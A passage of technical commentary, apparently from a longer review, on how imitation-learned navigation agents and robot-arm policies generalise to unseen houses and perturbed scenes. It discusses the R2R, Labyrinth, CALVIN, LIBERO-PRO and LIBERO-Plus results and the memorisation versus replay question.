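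A robot arm can therefore fail in the room where it trained without having memorised anything. A low training loss followed by poor performance is not enough to show memorisation, so researchers need to compare how the robot performs on its own in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

### An imitator with a limit on its questions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that never stops learning and can always hand a decision to the demonstrator. It starts with a weighted list of possible demonstrator policies and raises the weights of those that predict the demonstrator's actions well. At each step it considers every policy whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that policy and all heavier ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator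 to choose with the remaining probability.

Suppose two policies remain. One turns left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and the other turns left with 0.2 and right with 0.8. The imitator turns left with probability 0.2, turns right with 0.1 and asks with 0.7. If the two policies agreed, it would not ask. Cohen and colleagues call this imitator conservative because it underestimates the probability of each action, which makes it ask more often, unlike the conservative help-request policies in the navigation studies.

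Let q be the probability of asking at a given step, |A| the number of actions, and w the weight that the true demonstrator policy had at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, the expected number of steps at which the imitator asks with probability above any fixed level, such as 10 per cent, is also finite. The imitator may still never stop asking. If q fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and continue indefinitely.

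The list of policies can be infinite, but it must be countable and include the demonstrator's true policy. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of consideration is at most α/w. A small α therefore makes the imitator safer, but it weakens the limit on questions, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. The demonstrator must also remain available and act only on a history that the imitator can see, which rules out a teacher with a private floor plan.

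The theorem's numerical limit is extremely loose. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible demonstrator policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, on about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which even an imitator that queried at every step would satisfy. The theorem shows that queries eventually become rare, but it gives no practical estimate of their number.

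Tighter bounds exist when episodes restart and demonstrators are nearly deterministic. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Judah and colleagues that reduces the number of labels from order T³/ε to order T log(T³/ε), where ε is the error rate the designer will accept. For T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the number falls from 800,000 to about 270, ignoring constants.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator can complete training without an error and still ask for help in a new place, if the policies it compares have matched until then and begin to differ. An ordinary network ends training with a single policy, so it has no alternatives to compare. Unlike the other guarantees, the theorem also allows the environment to change in any way.

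### Two houses

Suppose every errand in house A takes 20 steps. At the third step, the robot reaches a junction with a striped rug. The kitchen and a dining table are to the left, and the robot can see the table. House B has the same rug, but the kitchen and table are to the right. One policy turns left at the rug, and another turns towards the table. Both match the teacher everywhere else on the teacher's route, but a robot that takes the wrong turn never recovers.

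| Policy | ε in house A | T²ε in house A | ε in house B | T²ε in house B | Steps lost in house B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the rug | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 18 |
| Turn towards the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit holds in both houses, but only if ε is measured in the house where the robot runs the errand. A robot that trains in house A cannot measure ε in house B. More tours of house A would not help. The log loss is zero for both policies, so it cannot be used to pick the better one. DAgger would not help either, because a robot walking by itself in house A turns left at the rug every time, and the teacher would make the same turn.

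The same is true of asking for help. A policy that never asks has an error rate of zero in house A, where the robot makes no mistakes, but in house B the robot is lost from the third step to the twentieth.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) states the general problem. If the teacher's routes in the two environments have no situations in common, even unlimited demonstrations from one cannot determine what the teacher would do in the other. The paper's method also uses recordings from the new environment that show where the teacher went but not which actions it chose. It looks for policies that fit all the training tours but disagree on the new recordings, and stops the robot at the first disagreement, which in house B would be at the rug.

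Goel and colleagues prove that such a robot rarely stops in the training environment and that, in a new environment, it does almost as well as the teacher until it stops. They set no limit on how often it stops in the new environment, so a robot that halted at the third step of every errand in house B would satisfy the guarantee.

The log-loss argument can extend to new houses if there are many training houses, drawn at random from the same population as the test houses. But each house then counts as one example, however many errands it contains. The 2018 study had 94,798 training errands in 61 houses. Suppose its robot had only a million possible policies and had learned one that matched the teacher on every training errand. Then, with 99 per cent confidence, the robot would depart from the teacher on at most 0.02 per cent of new errands in the same houses. For new houses, the same calculation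 guarantees only that the robot would match the teacher on every errand in about 70 per cent of houses.

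## Success in seen and unseen environments

Guarantees about how an agent will perform in a new house are weak, so researchers have to measure its performance there. The success rates of imitation-trained agents have often fallen a lot in new places, although those of the best recent indoor navigators fall almost not at all. It is harder to establish the cause of the drop than its size.

### Mazes the agent has not seen

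Labyrinth gives the cleanest comparison. Gavenski and Rodrigues generated 300 different five-by-five mazes and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. The start was always the lower-left tile and the goal the upper-right one. The teacher was a program that found the shortest path. Because the agent received an image of the whole maze, the teacher had no information that the agent lacked, unlike the teacher in the 2018 navigation study.

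| Agent | Training mazes solved (%) | Validation (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour cloning, trained ten times longer | 100 | 41 | 34 |
| Behaviour cloning, stronger image encoder | 100 | 56 | 53 |

DAgger raised success in the training mazes by 20 points but barely changed it in new ones. All the extra labels came from the same 100 maze layouts.

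Longer training improved behaviour cloning far more. As success in the training mazes rose from 37 to 100 per cent, success in the test mazes rose from 2 to 34 per cent. If fitting the training mazes had caused the failures in new ones, test success should have stalled or fallen. The original agent was probably undertrained, and much of what it learned later carried over to new mazes. The generalisation gap is misleading here because it grew from 35 to 66 percentage points while the agent got much better at new mazes.

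With 100 test mazes, chance could easily explain the seven-point gap between the longer-trained agent's validation and test scores, but it is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between the two encoders' test scores. Gavenski and Rodrigues think the better encoder picked up more useful features of the images without learning to find a route. They found that the training images a network treated as most similar to a new one had the same walls around the agent, even when the agent was somewhere else in the maze.

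The two agents with perfect training scores failed in 66 and 47 of the 100 test mazes. Because neither failed in a training maze, both would be a poor source of lessons about asking for help. This is the situation Nguyen and colleagues described, in which an agent rarely errs in training but often errs elsewhere. It also occurs in an agent that generalises comparatively well, so an agent can make too few training mistakes to learn from even if it has learned more than its training episodes.

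The gap vanished in smaller mazes. Behaviour cloning solved 34 per cent of the four-by-four training mazes and 37 per cent of the test ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out that small mazes with different walls often share a path from start to goal. There are 6 direct routes, which go only up and right, in a three-by-three maze, 20 in a four-by-four and 70 in a five-by-five. A hundred four-by-four training mazes probably cover most of the 20 direct routes, so an agent could solve many new mazes with a route from its training data.

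When Gavenski and Rodrigues kept the maze walls the same and moved only the starting tile, the agents did about as well as in training. When the researchers also moved the goal, all six methods failed in every five-by-five maze. The goal had always been in the upper-right corner during training, so the agents could have learned to head for that corner without looking for the goal tile, much as the CoinRun agent ran past its coin.

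### Following directions in scanned houses

Photorealistic navigation gives a less controlled comparison, but one much closer to the 2018 study. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room (R2R), in which an agent follows written directions such as "Leave the office and take a left" and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. R2R takes its houses from the same collection of scans as the 2018 study and uses the same number of houses for training, validation and the final test as that study did.

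Anderson and colleagues trained a network in two ways. In teacher-forcing, a form of behaviour cloning, the agent followed the shortest path throughout training. In student-forcing, an online version of DAgger, it chose its own moves.

| Agent | Success in seen houses (%) | Success in unseen validation houses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Teacher-forcing | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Student-forcing | 38.6 | 21.8 |

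Letting the agent act during training raised its success rate by 11.5 percentage points in seen houses but only 2.2 in unseen ones, the same lopsided pattern as in Labyrinth. People who followed the directions in the final test houses succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time, so the task was feasible in an unfamiliar house.

The random agent faces a random direction and makes five forward moves. It did equally well in both sets of houses, which suggests that neither set had easier distances or layouts. This check is rough because the agent ignores the directions and the images, so its score can't show whether they are harder to interpret in one set. The random agent scored 13.2 per cent in the final test houses, so those may be slightly harder.

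Success in unseen houses levelled off early in training, while success in seen houses kept rising, even though Anderson and colleagues used dropout and a penalty on large weights. Unlike in Labyrinth, the extra fitting did little to improve success in unseen houses. However, the agent did not get worse in unseen houses as it continued to learn the seen ones.

### Looking for the cause of the gap

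The gap persisted in later agents. *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) lists ten earlier R2R agents. Nine had gaps of about 10 to 31 points, and the tenth had no gap but succeeded only 31 per cent of the time in both seen and unseen houses.

To find the cause, they trained an agent by imitation alone. It succeeded on 88.3 per cent of its training tasks, 56.1 per cent of new tasks in the same houses and 47.5 per cent of tasks in other houses. Of the 41-point drop, 32 points occurred between the training tasks and new tasks in the same houses, which a comparison of seen and unseen test scores does not measure. The agent evidently relied much more on the particular episodes than on the particular houses. Nguyen and colleagues suspected this kind of memorisation in their own agent, which performed a different task in houses from the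 same collection.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how familiar a place was to the agent. They divided the training houses into two parts, by area or by floor, and trained an agent only on tasks from one part. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Houses divided by area | Houses divided by floor |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| New tasks that cross a training path | 58.9 | 62.5 |
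| New tasks elsewhere in the same houses | 52.6 | 47.8 |
| Tasks in other houses | 46.7 | 42.4 |

The agent succeeded less often the further its tasks were from the training paths. Its success rate was only 5.4 points higher on an untrained floor of a familiar house than in a house it had never seen, so most of the benefit of a familiar house came from the specific places the agent had passed through in training. The sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty, because those on untrained floors came from only 29 houses, while those that crossed a training path came from 56.

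Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each test instruction resembled those in training. Their agent did better with familiar phrasing, but when instructions were equally familiar, it still succeeded more often in seen houses than in unseen ones, so unfamiliar wording did not explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues next replaced all the agent's image features with zeros, leaving it only the directions and positions of the neighbouring viewpoints. It succeeded in 38.5 per cent of tasks in seen houses and 41.0 per cent in unseen ones. The image features had therefore raised its success rate by 17.6 points in seen houses but only 6.5 in unseen ones. They conclude that the agent had not overfitted to the layout of the houses, and that the problem lay in its visual input.

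I think that goes a little too far on layout.

 

A sighted agent might recognise a striped rug and remember that the kitchen is to the left. Without vision, it cannot tell which house it is in, so it cannot use any memory of the layout. The blinding test therefore rules out an agent that memorises layouts independently of appearance, but not one that relies on appearance to recall them.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the form of the visual information. Their ordinary agent received features from ResNet, an image-recognition network, which preserve details such as colour and texture. They trained new agents on more abstract descriptions of each view:

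| Description of each view | Success in seen houses (%) | Success in unseen houses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| Probabilities of 1,000 image labels | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| Areas of detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 |
| Areas of 42 semantic classes, predicted by a network | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| Areas of the same classes, from the dataset's own labels | 55.6 | 56.2 |

The image labels closed the gap mainly by lowering success in seen houses. Success fell by nine points there and rose by less than one in unseen houses, as we would expect if the labels merely made particular rooms harder to recognise. The dataset's own labels were more useful, raising success by 8.7 points in unseen houses with almost no loss in seen ones. The agent with these labels did equally well in both sets, so the unseen houses cannot have been much harder in themselves. The ordinary agent's extra failures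 in unseen houses came largely from how it used the appearance of the rooms.

Another way to test whether agents do worse in unseen houses because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder is to let the agent practise in them. In *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (2019), an agent explored the unseen houses and imitated its own best attempts. The gap between seen and unseen houses fell from 30.7 to 11.7 points, which suggests that the unseen houses were not simply harder. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the method also used the test instructions, so the agent may partly have learned the test tasks.

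Appearance explains only part of the gap between seen and unseen houses. In Room-for-Room, which joins R2R paths into longer ones, the ordinary agent scored 54.6 per cent in seen houses and 30.7 in unseen ones. With the dataset's own labels, the scores were 47.6 and 35.9, so about half the gap remained. When Zhang and colleagues gave the predicted classes to two other R2R agents, the gaps shrank from 25.9 to 14.4 points and from 21.1 to 7.9.

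The gap between success in seen and unseen environments also depends on how researchers separate the two. Touchdown, a navigation task on city streets, did not originally keep the training streets separate from the test streets. An agent completed 15.0 per cent of the development tasks and 14.2 per cent of the test tasks, so it appeared to generalise very well. When Zhang and colleagues divided the city by latitude and trained the agent on one part, it completed 17.5 per cent of tasks in that part and 5.3 per cent in the other.

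### How large the gap is now

On R2R, the gap has nearly closed. In *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used one network to write directions for unlabelled paths and another to follow them. They kept the directions as training data if the second network followed the intended path, and repeated the process as both networks improved. The resulting agent's success rate in the final test houses was within a point of the human rate. The table compares it with earlier models that Wang and colleagues list and with a newer model that estimates how much of the directions it has already carried out, from *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

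| R2R agent | Seen houses (%) | Unseen validation houses (%) | Final test houses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2017 | 39 | 22 | 20 |
| Speaker-Follower, 2018 | 66 | 36 | 35 |
| HAMT, 2021 | 76 | 66 | 65 |
| DUET, 2022 | 79 | 72 | 69 |
| ScaleVLN, 2023 | 81 | 81 | 80 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 81 | 77 | 74 |

From 2018 to 2024, success rose by 21 points in seen houses and 50 in unseen ones. The gap closed because agents learned more that carried over to new houses. Wang and colleagues used training data from 860 environments instead of 61, and in *LightNav-0* (2026) a wider range of environments helped more than extra data alone.

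With about 1,000 tasks in seen houses, chance could easily produce a one-point gap. The agent was slightly less efficient in unseen houses, scoring 79 compared with 83 in seen houses when Wang and colleagues penalised success for detours.

The gap between seen and unseen houses is still larger on longer, less simplified tasks. On RxR, which has longer paths and more detailed directions, Huang and colleagues' agent succeeded in 85.9 per cent of tasks in seen houses and 74.5 per cent in unseen ones. It beat PRET, the earlier model on which they based their training, by 6.6 percentage points in seen houses but only 1.7 in unseen ones. On the English part of RxR, Wang and colleagues' agent scored 82.9 per cent in seen houses and 78.8 per cent in unseen ones.

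In R2R-CE, the agent moves continuously through the house instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026) reports that its own agent succeeded 68.8 per cent of the time in seen houses and 60.3 per cent in unseen ones. The gap between the two scores is a poor way to rank models. In the same comparison, NaVILA had a smaller gap, with 56.4 and 54.0 per cent, but succeeded less often in both settings. Uni-NaVid scored 59.1 and 47.0 per cent, slightly better than NaVILA in seen houses but clearly worse in unseen ones.

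DAgger can also help in new houses, though Labyrinth alone might suggest otherwise. In *SimpleVLN* (2026), adding DAgger data to expert demonstrations raised success in unseen houses on R2R-CE by 7.5 points, to 65.4 per cent, and further training by trial and error raised it to 70.1. The demonstrations already covered many more buildings, so the agent may have been competent enough in a new house to benefit from learning how to recover. Recovery may also be a more general skill when an agent moves continuously, because backing away from a door frame works in any house, while the way out of a dead end depends on the particular maze.

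For many recent models, researchers concentrate on the unseen score. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports 57.5 per cent on the unseen R2R-CE houses, and *PoseVLN* (2026) reports 64.6 per cent. A buyer of a household robot would want to know these scores, but without a seen score, readers can't tell how much worse the agent performs in unfamiliar houses than in those it trained on.

The people who build the agents are also becoming more familiar with the unseen houses. *PoseVLN* reports that the official test server for R2R-CE closed in January 2026, that the goals of the test tasks remain secret, and that the organisers recommend the unseen validation houses for future comparisons. According to *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), that set has 1,839 episodes but only 11 buildings. Researchers can test many versions of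 an agent in those buildings and publish the best, so they choose it partly for how well it does there, even though it never trained there. On R2R, Huang and colleagues' agent scored three points lower in the final test houses than in the unseen validation houses. That drop could reflect this kind of selection, or the test houses could just be harder, since the random agent also did about three points worse there.

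### A robot arm in a fourth environment

CALVIN applies the same idea to simulated robot arms. In its most demanding split, a policy trains in environments A, B and C, then attempts 1,000 chains of five tasks in environment D. The main score is the average number of tasks completed before the first failure. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) added a training step to two vision-language-action models to make their internal representations of a scene also reflect the structure of the teacher's movements. The average rose from 4.28 to 4.40 tasks for OpenVLA-OFT and from 4.42 to 4.53 for VLA-Adapter.

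These results include no score for chains in environments A, B or C, so we cannot calculate the gap, but we can bound it. No policy can complete more than five tasks per chain, so the better model can have lost at most 0.47 tasks per chain by moving to environment D. OpenVLA, an older model in the same comparison, completed 3.27 tasks, so its gap could be as large as 1.73. Because only one environment was held out, we cannot tell from these scores how much results would vary between new environments.

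The chains also mix two kinds of distribution shift: the unseen environment and the unfamiliar situations that the robot's own actions create. Without the extra training step, OpenVLA-OFT completed the first task in 96.9 per cent of chains and all five in 72.9 per cent. If it had been equally reliable on every task, it would have completed all five in 85 per cent (0.969⁵). The later tasks may be harder, but they also begin wherever the robot left its arm and the objects after the previous task. Some of the failures in environment D may therefore come from situations that the robot created itself, and might also have happened in A, B or C.

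## Perturbation and replay tests of robot manipulation policies

CALVIN tests a robot arm in an environment where it has never trained. LIBERO, the benchmark that developers of vision-language-action models use most, changes very little between training and test. A robot can complete more than 90 per cent of LIBERO's tasks by repeating learned movements almost exactly. Some researchers have therefore deliberately changed LIBERO's scenes, using what are called perturbations, to measure how often robots still succeed. Others have measured how well programs perform when they can only replay recorded actions.

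### Test tasks that are almost training tasks

LIBERO simulates a robot arm that carries out instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most developers report results on four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies where a bowl stands, the Object suite varies which grocery item the robot must fetch, and the Goal suite varies what the robot must do. The fourth suite, known as Long or LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

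Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that each test task has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye.

In the Object suite, even that variation is mostly missing. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, compared the task files with the starting positions that LIBERO supplies for testing. The task files allow the item to be fetched to start anywhere in a square 5 cm wide, but the supplied positions span at most 1.9 cm, and in six of the ten tasks the item always starts at the same point. The other three suites use the full range that their task files specify.

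To test whether this matters, Allada and colleagues gave a simple pick-and-place program the average positions of the alphabet soup and the basket, but no camera image or instruction. The program succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the supplied starting positions, but in only 10 of 30 when the soup could start anywhere in the square. Given the soup's true position, it succeeded in all 30, so the new positions were not too hard to reach. The experiment covers one task and shows only that a program can score well on it without a camera image; a trained policy might still use the image.

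### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO-PRO keeps LIBERO's tasks and applies one of five perturbations:

- Appearance: objects have a different colour, texture or size.
- Position: objects exchange places.
- Wording: a paraphrase replaces the instruction.
- Task: the robot must do something else, such as pick up the butter instead of the mug.
- Environment: the task moves to a different table. (Five of the LIBERO-10 tasks already take place on that table, so they stay the same.)

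Zhou and colleagues publish a leaderboard with the software. The table shows success rates in per cent for three VLAs, averaged over the four suites. The company Physical Intelligence developed π0 and its successor π0.5.

| Perturbation | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Environment | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

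When objects swapped places, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0.00 in all four suites. π0.5 scored from 0.08 in LIBERO-10 to 0.38 in the Goal suite.

New colours and new wording do not change the correct movement, so a robot that exactly repeated its training movements would pass both tests. The benchmark's overall score is therefore misleading. OpenVLA scored 0.52 overall despite failing every position and task test.

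Zhou and colleagues also describe how the robots failed. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they moved the bottle, the arm tended to go to the old spot. Replacing the instruction with a meaningless string of letters barely changed the arm's movement.

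They conclude that the models rely on rote recall. They give no counts for their examples, and some have other explanations. No demonstration shows what to do when the requested object is missing, so the robot has not been trained to stop or ask. Each instruction is paired with one layout in training, so the robot can often recognise the task from the camera image and has little need to read the instruction. Reaching for the bottle's old position when the bottle is visible elsewhere is better evidence of rote recall, because the robot has the information it needs and the correct action is still to pick up the bottle.

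### The wrong instruction

The zero scores in the task test may partly result from how the benchmark supplies instructions. In LIBERO, the instruction appears both inside the task file and in the file's name. The wording and task perturbations change only the version inside the file. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the file's name, and that the usual test programs pass this unchanged version to the policy.

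With such a program, the wording test changes nothing. In the task test, the robot is told to pick up the mug but fails because it has not picked up the butter, so even a robot that understood every instruction would fail.

In their guide to running the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues do not specify which version the policy should receive. Singh and Kanjilal report that the maintainers recommended the rewritten version in a public thread about the fault. It is not known which version each group on the leaderboard used.

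Someone else tested π0.5 with both versions of the instructions and posted the results in another forum thread, which Singh and Kanjilal cite. With the original instructions, the overall score was 0.54, close to the leaderboard's 0.53, and the task score was 0.04. With the rewritten instructions, the task score rose to 0.26, compared with 0.01 on the leaderboard. It ranged from 0.10 in the Object suite to 0.53 in the Spatial suite. Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat these tests, so the 0.26 figure comes only from the forum post.

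If the figure is right, π0.5 uses its instructions at least some of the time, since its success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.26 when only the instruction changed. It still failed about three quarters of the tasks with the correct instruction, so the fault explains only part of the collapse.

The fault cannot explain the position results, because the instruction is supposed to stay the same in that test. The forum post gives π0.5 a position score of 0.27, against 0.21 on the leaderboard. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 themselves on the Object suite with exchanged positions, and it succeeded in 19.5 per cent of 200 episodes. The leaderboard figure for that suite is 17 per cent.

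### How far an object can move

LIBERO-PRO also includes a graded test, in which the object to be picked up moves a set distance along one side of the table or the other. Zhou and colleagues plotted the distances in unexplained "units". Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 14 cm and π0.5 beyond 28 cm.

They then ran the test on π0.5 and their own policy, RageVLA, with 200 episodes at each distance. The figures are percentage success rates, and x and y are the two directions.

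| Distance moved | π0.5, x | π0.5, y | RageVLA, x | RageVLA, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| 7 cm | 91.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7.0 | 86.5 | 49.5 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 44.5 | 26.0 |

Half of the episodes at 35 cm are impossible for any policy, for example because the object is out of reach or the basket has moved off the table. RageVLA succeeded in 83 per cent of the remaining episodes in one direction and 52 per cent in the other, while π0.5 still scored zero.

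The results for π0.5 do not look like pure replay. When Allada and colleagues shifted the grasp point in their pick-and-place program by 4 cm, it failed all 20 trials. The program was a different controller, but its failure suggests that a grasp allows little error. π0.5 succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the object 7 cm from its usual place, so it must have been adjusting its movements to visual input. The adjustment became less reliable as the object was placed farther from its usual position, and eventually failed altogether.

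π0.5 had no failures in the original layouts, so a help-request policy trained on its failures there would have had no examples to learn from. But π0.5 failed about nine times in ten once the object was 28 cm away.

### Training on rearranged scenes

Singh and Kanjilal argue that LIBERO's demonstrations give a policy no reason to separate an object from its location. To provide one, they turned the human demonstrations into new ones with the objects in different places. They divided each demonstration into phases, such as approaching the soup and grasping it, and moved the gripper's path along with the object:

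new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

A pose is a position and an orientation. Multiplying the last two terms gives the gripper's pose relative to the object, and applying the first term moves that pose to the object's new location. If the gripper was 10 cm above the soup in the original demonstration, it will be 10 cm above the soup wherever the soup is now. The researchers joined the phases, ran each new demonstration in the simulator and kept it only if the task succeeded.

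The training set had 132,610 trajectories, nearly all with different layouts. Tasks were also moved to other tables and rooms, and the instructions were paraphrased. None of the layouts came from LIBERO-PRO.

RageVLA has a separate vision module that lists the objects and their positions for the network that chooses the movements. When the objects' positions were exchanged, it succeeded in 59 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 21 per cent for π0.5 on the leaderboard. In the task test it scored 52 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in the forum post. On the original LIBERO tasks it scored 96 per cent, slightly below the best models.

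Singh and Kanjilal tested whether the policy used the object positions it received. They gave each object in the list the position of the next one and left the camera images unchanged. Success on the Object suite fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent in the original layouts, where a memorised movement would have worked, and to 3 per cent in layouts with exchanged object positions. The robot was therefore mostly moving to the positions in the list. When they removed the list entirely, success in the original layouts stayed at 96.5 per cent, so the policy could also find objects from its other inputs.

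The improvement cannot be attributed to the rearranged scenes alone, because RageVLA also differs from π0.5 in its inputs and design. Singh and Kanjilal did not train either model on the other's data, and they trained RageVLA only once for each of two sizes. Training on rearranged scenes also did not solve every position test. In the Goal suite with exchanged positions, RageVLA succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes, slightly fewer than π0.5.

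### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of perturbations. Its 10,030 test cases vary seven factors, including the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. The table shows success rates in per cent for π0 and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites. The last column shows that version's success rates after further training on altered scenes.

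| Factor changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All cases | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

π0 succeeded in 69 per cent of the cases with a changed object layout, although it had failed every position test in LIBERO-PRO. The tests differ in severity. LIBERO-PRO makes objects exchange places, whereas many of the layout cases in LIBERO-Plus only add objects to the scene. When Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of layout change, extra objects did little harm to several models, including π0, and moving the target did much more.

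For the retraining, they generated more than 20,000 successful trajectories in altered scenes. The overall score rose to 79.6 per cent according to their text, or 79.5 according to their table. The same automated process produced the altered scenes for training and for the test, so the result shows that the model could learn to cope with these kinds of change, but not how it would cope with others.

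The improvement was also uneven. Success with a new camera viewpoint rose by 37 points, but with a new starting pose it rose by less than 9, to 30 per cent. One likely reason is that a new viewpoint changes what the robot sees but not the movement it must make. From a new starting pose, the arm has to follow a path that the original demonstrations do not contain. This is the weakness of behaviour cloning that Ross and colleagues described, and it can occur without memorisation.

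Fei and colleagues blacked out camera images to test whether the robots used them. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out. With only the fixed camera blacked out, three models used the wrist camera and still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of tasks. So these models were not replaying movements without using the images, although black images are so unlike anything in training that they might disrupt any policy.

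The same researchers found that some models made little use of language. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite but much worse on long tasks. When they changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. Because the researchers changed the instruction explicitly, this result supports Zhou and colleagues' claim about language without depending on their faulty test. The evidence is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT, and the claim may be less true of π0.5.

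Success falls further when several things change at once. If one change alone reduces success from 100 to 80 per cent, and another alone reduces it to 50, the robot would succeed 40 per cent of the time with both, provided their effects were independent. In tests of pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicts. An unfamiliar kitchen changes the camera view, the lighting and the objects together, so scores for single changes probably overestimate how well a robot would do there.

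Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus even without training on altered scenes. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 77.3 per cent for a model trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, the highest in its comparison and only about two points below the retrained OpenVLA-OFT.

Their model stores the internal states that the network produced during successful episodes, retrieves fragments that suit the current situation, and adjusts them to what the robot now sees. The model it builds on, which has no such store, scored 73.2 per cent. Storing details of past episodes can therefore help a robot in altered scenes, if those details still apply there.

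### Programs that only replay

Replay programs show how high a policy can score by only reusing recorded actions. Gavenski and Rodrigues solved MountainCar by replaying one recorded episode, and nearly matched the expert on Hopper by copying the action from the nearest recorded state. In MountainCar, new episodes hardly differed from old ones. A new starting state was on average about 0.002 units from the nearest one in the training data, on a track 1.8 units long.

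The MountainCar program reuses actions without checking the car's state, so it would fail if someone pushed the car. The Hopper program also reuses actions, but it looks up the robot's state at every moment, so it can respond to a disturbance as long as a similar state appears in the recordings. A robot can therefore react to its surroundings while only repeating actions from its training data.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies, a popular kind of robot policy, work in much the same way. A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the noise in steps, guided by the camera images. Developers typically train such a policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the network often has more than 100 million parameters.

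The researchers trained a policy to grasp a cup with a real robot arm. They gave it 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place, but never in a square in the middle of the table. To test the policy, they put the cup between the training positions, moved it through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests they left the cup where it had been in training and added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

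To measure how closely the robot copied a demonstration, they used the score

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest training movement) / (distance between the two nearest training movements)

Suppose the two nearest training movements are 4 cm apart on average. A movement halfway between them is 2 cm from each and scores 0.5. One that stays within 0.2 cm of a training movement scores 0.95.

The scores were close to 1 when the cup was in a familiar place. When the cup was between training positions, the robot closely followed one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. Even when given a picture of a cat or a dog, it produced a movement from its training data. In unfamiliar scenes, it often produced the same one or two movements.

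The score measures copying, not success. A copied movement can still pick up a cup that is close enough to its position in the demonstration, and the policy can correct itself because it keeps choosing new sequences as new images arrive.

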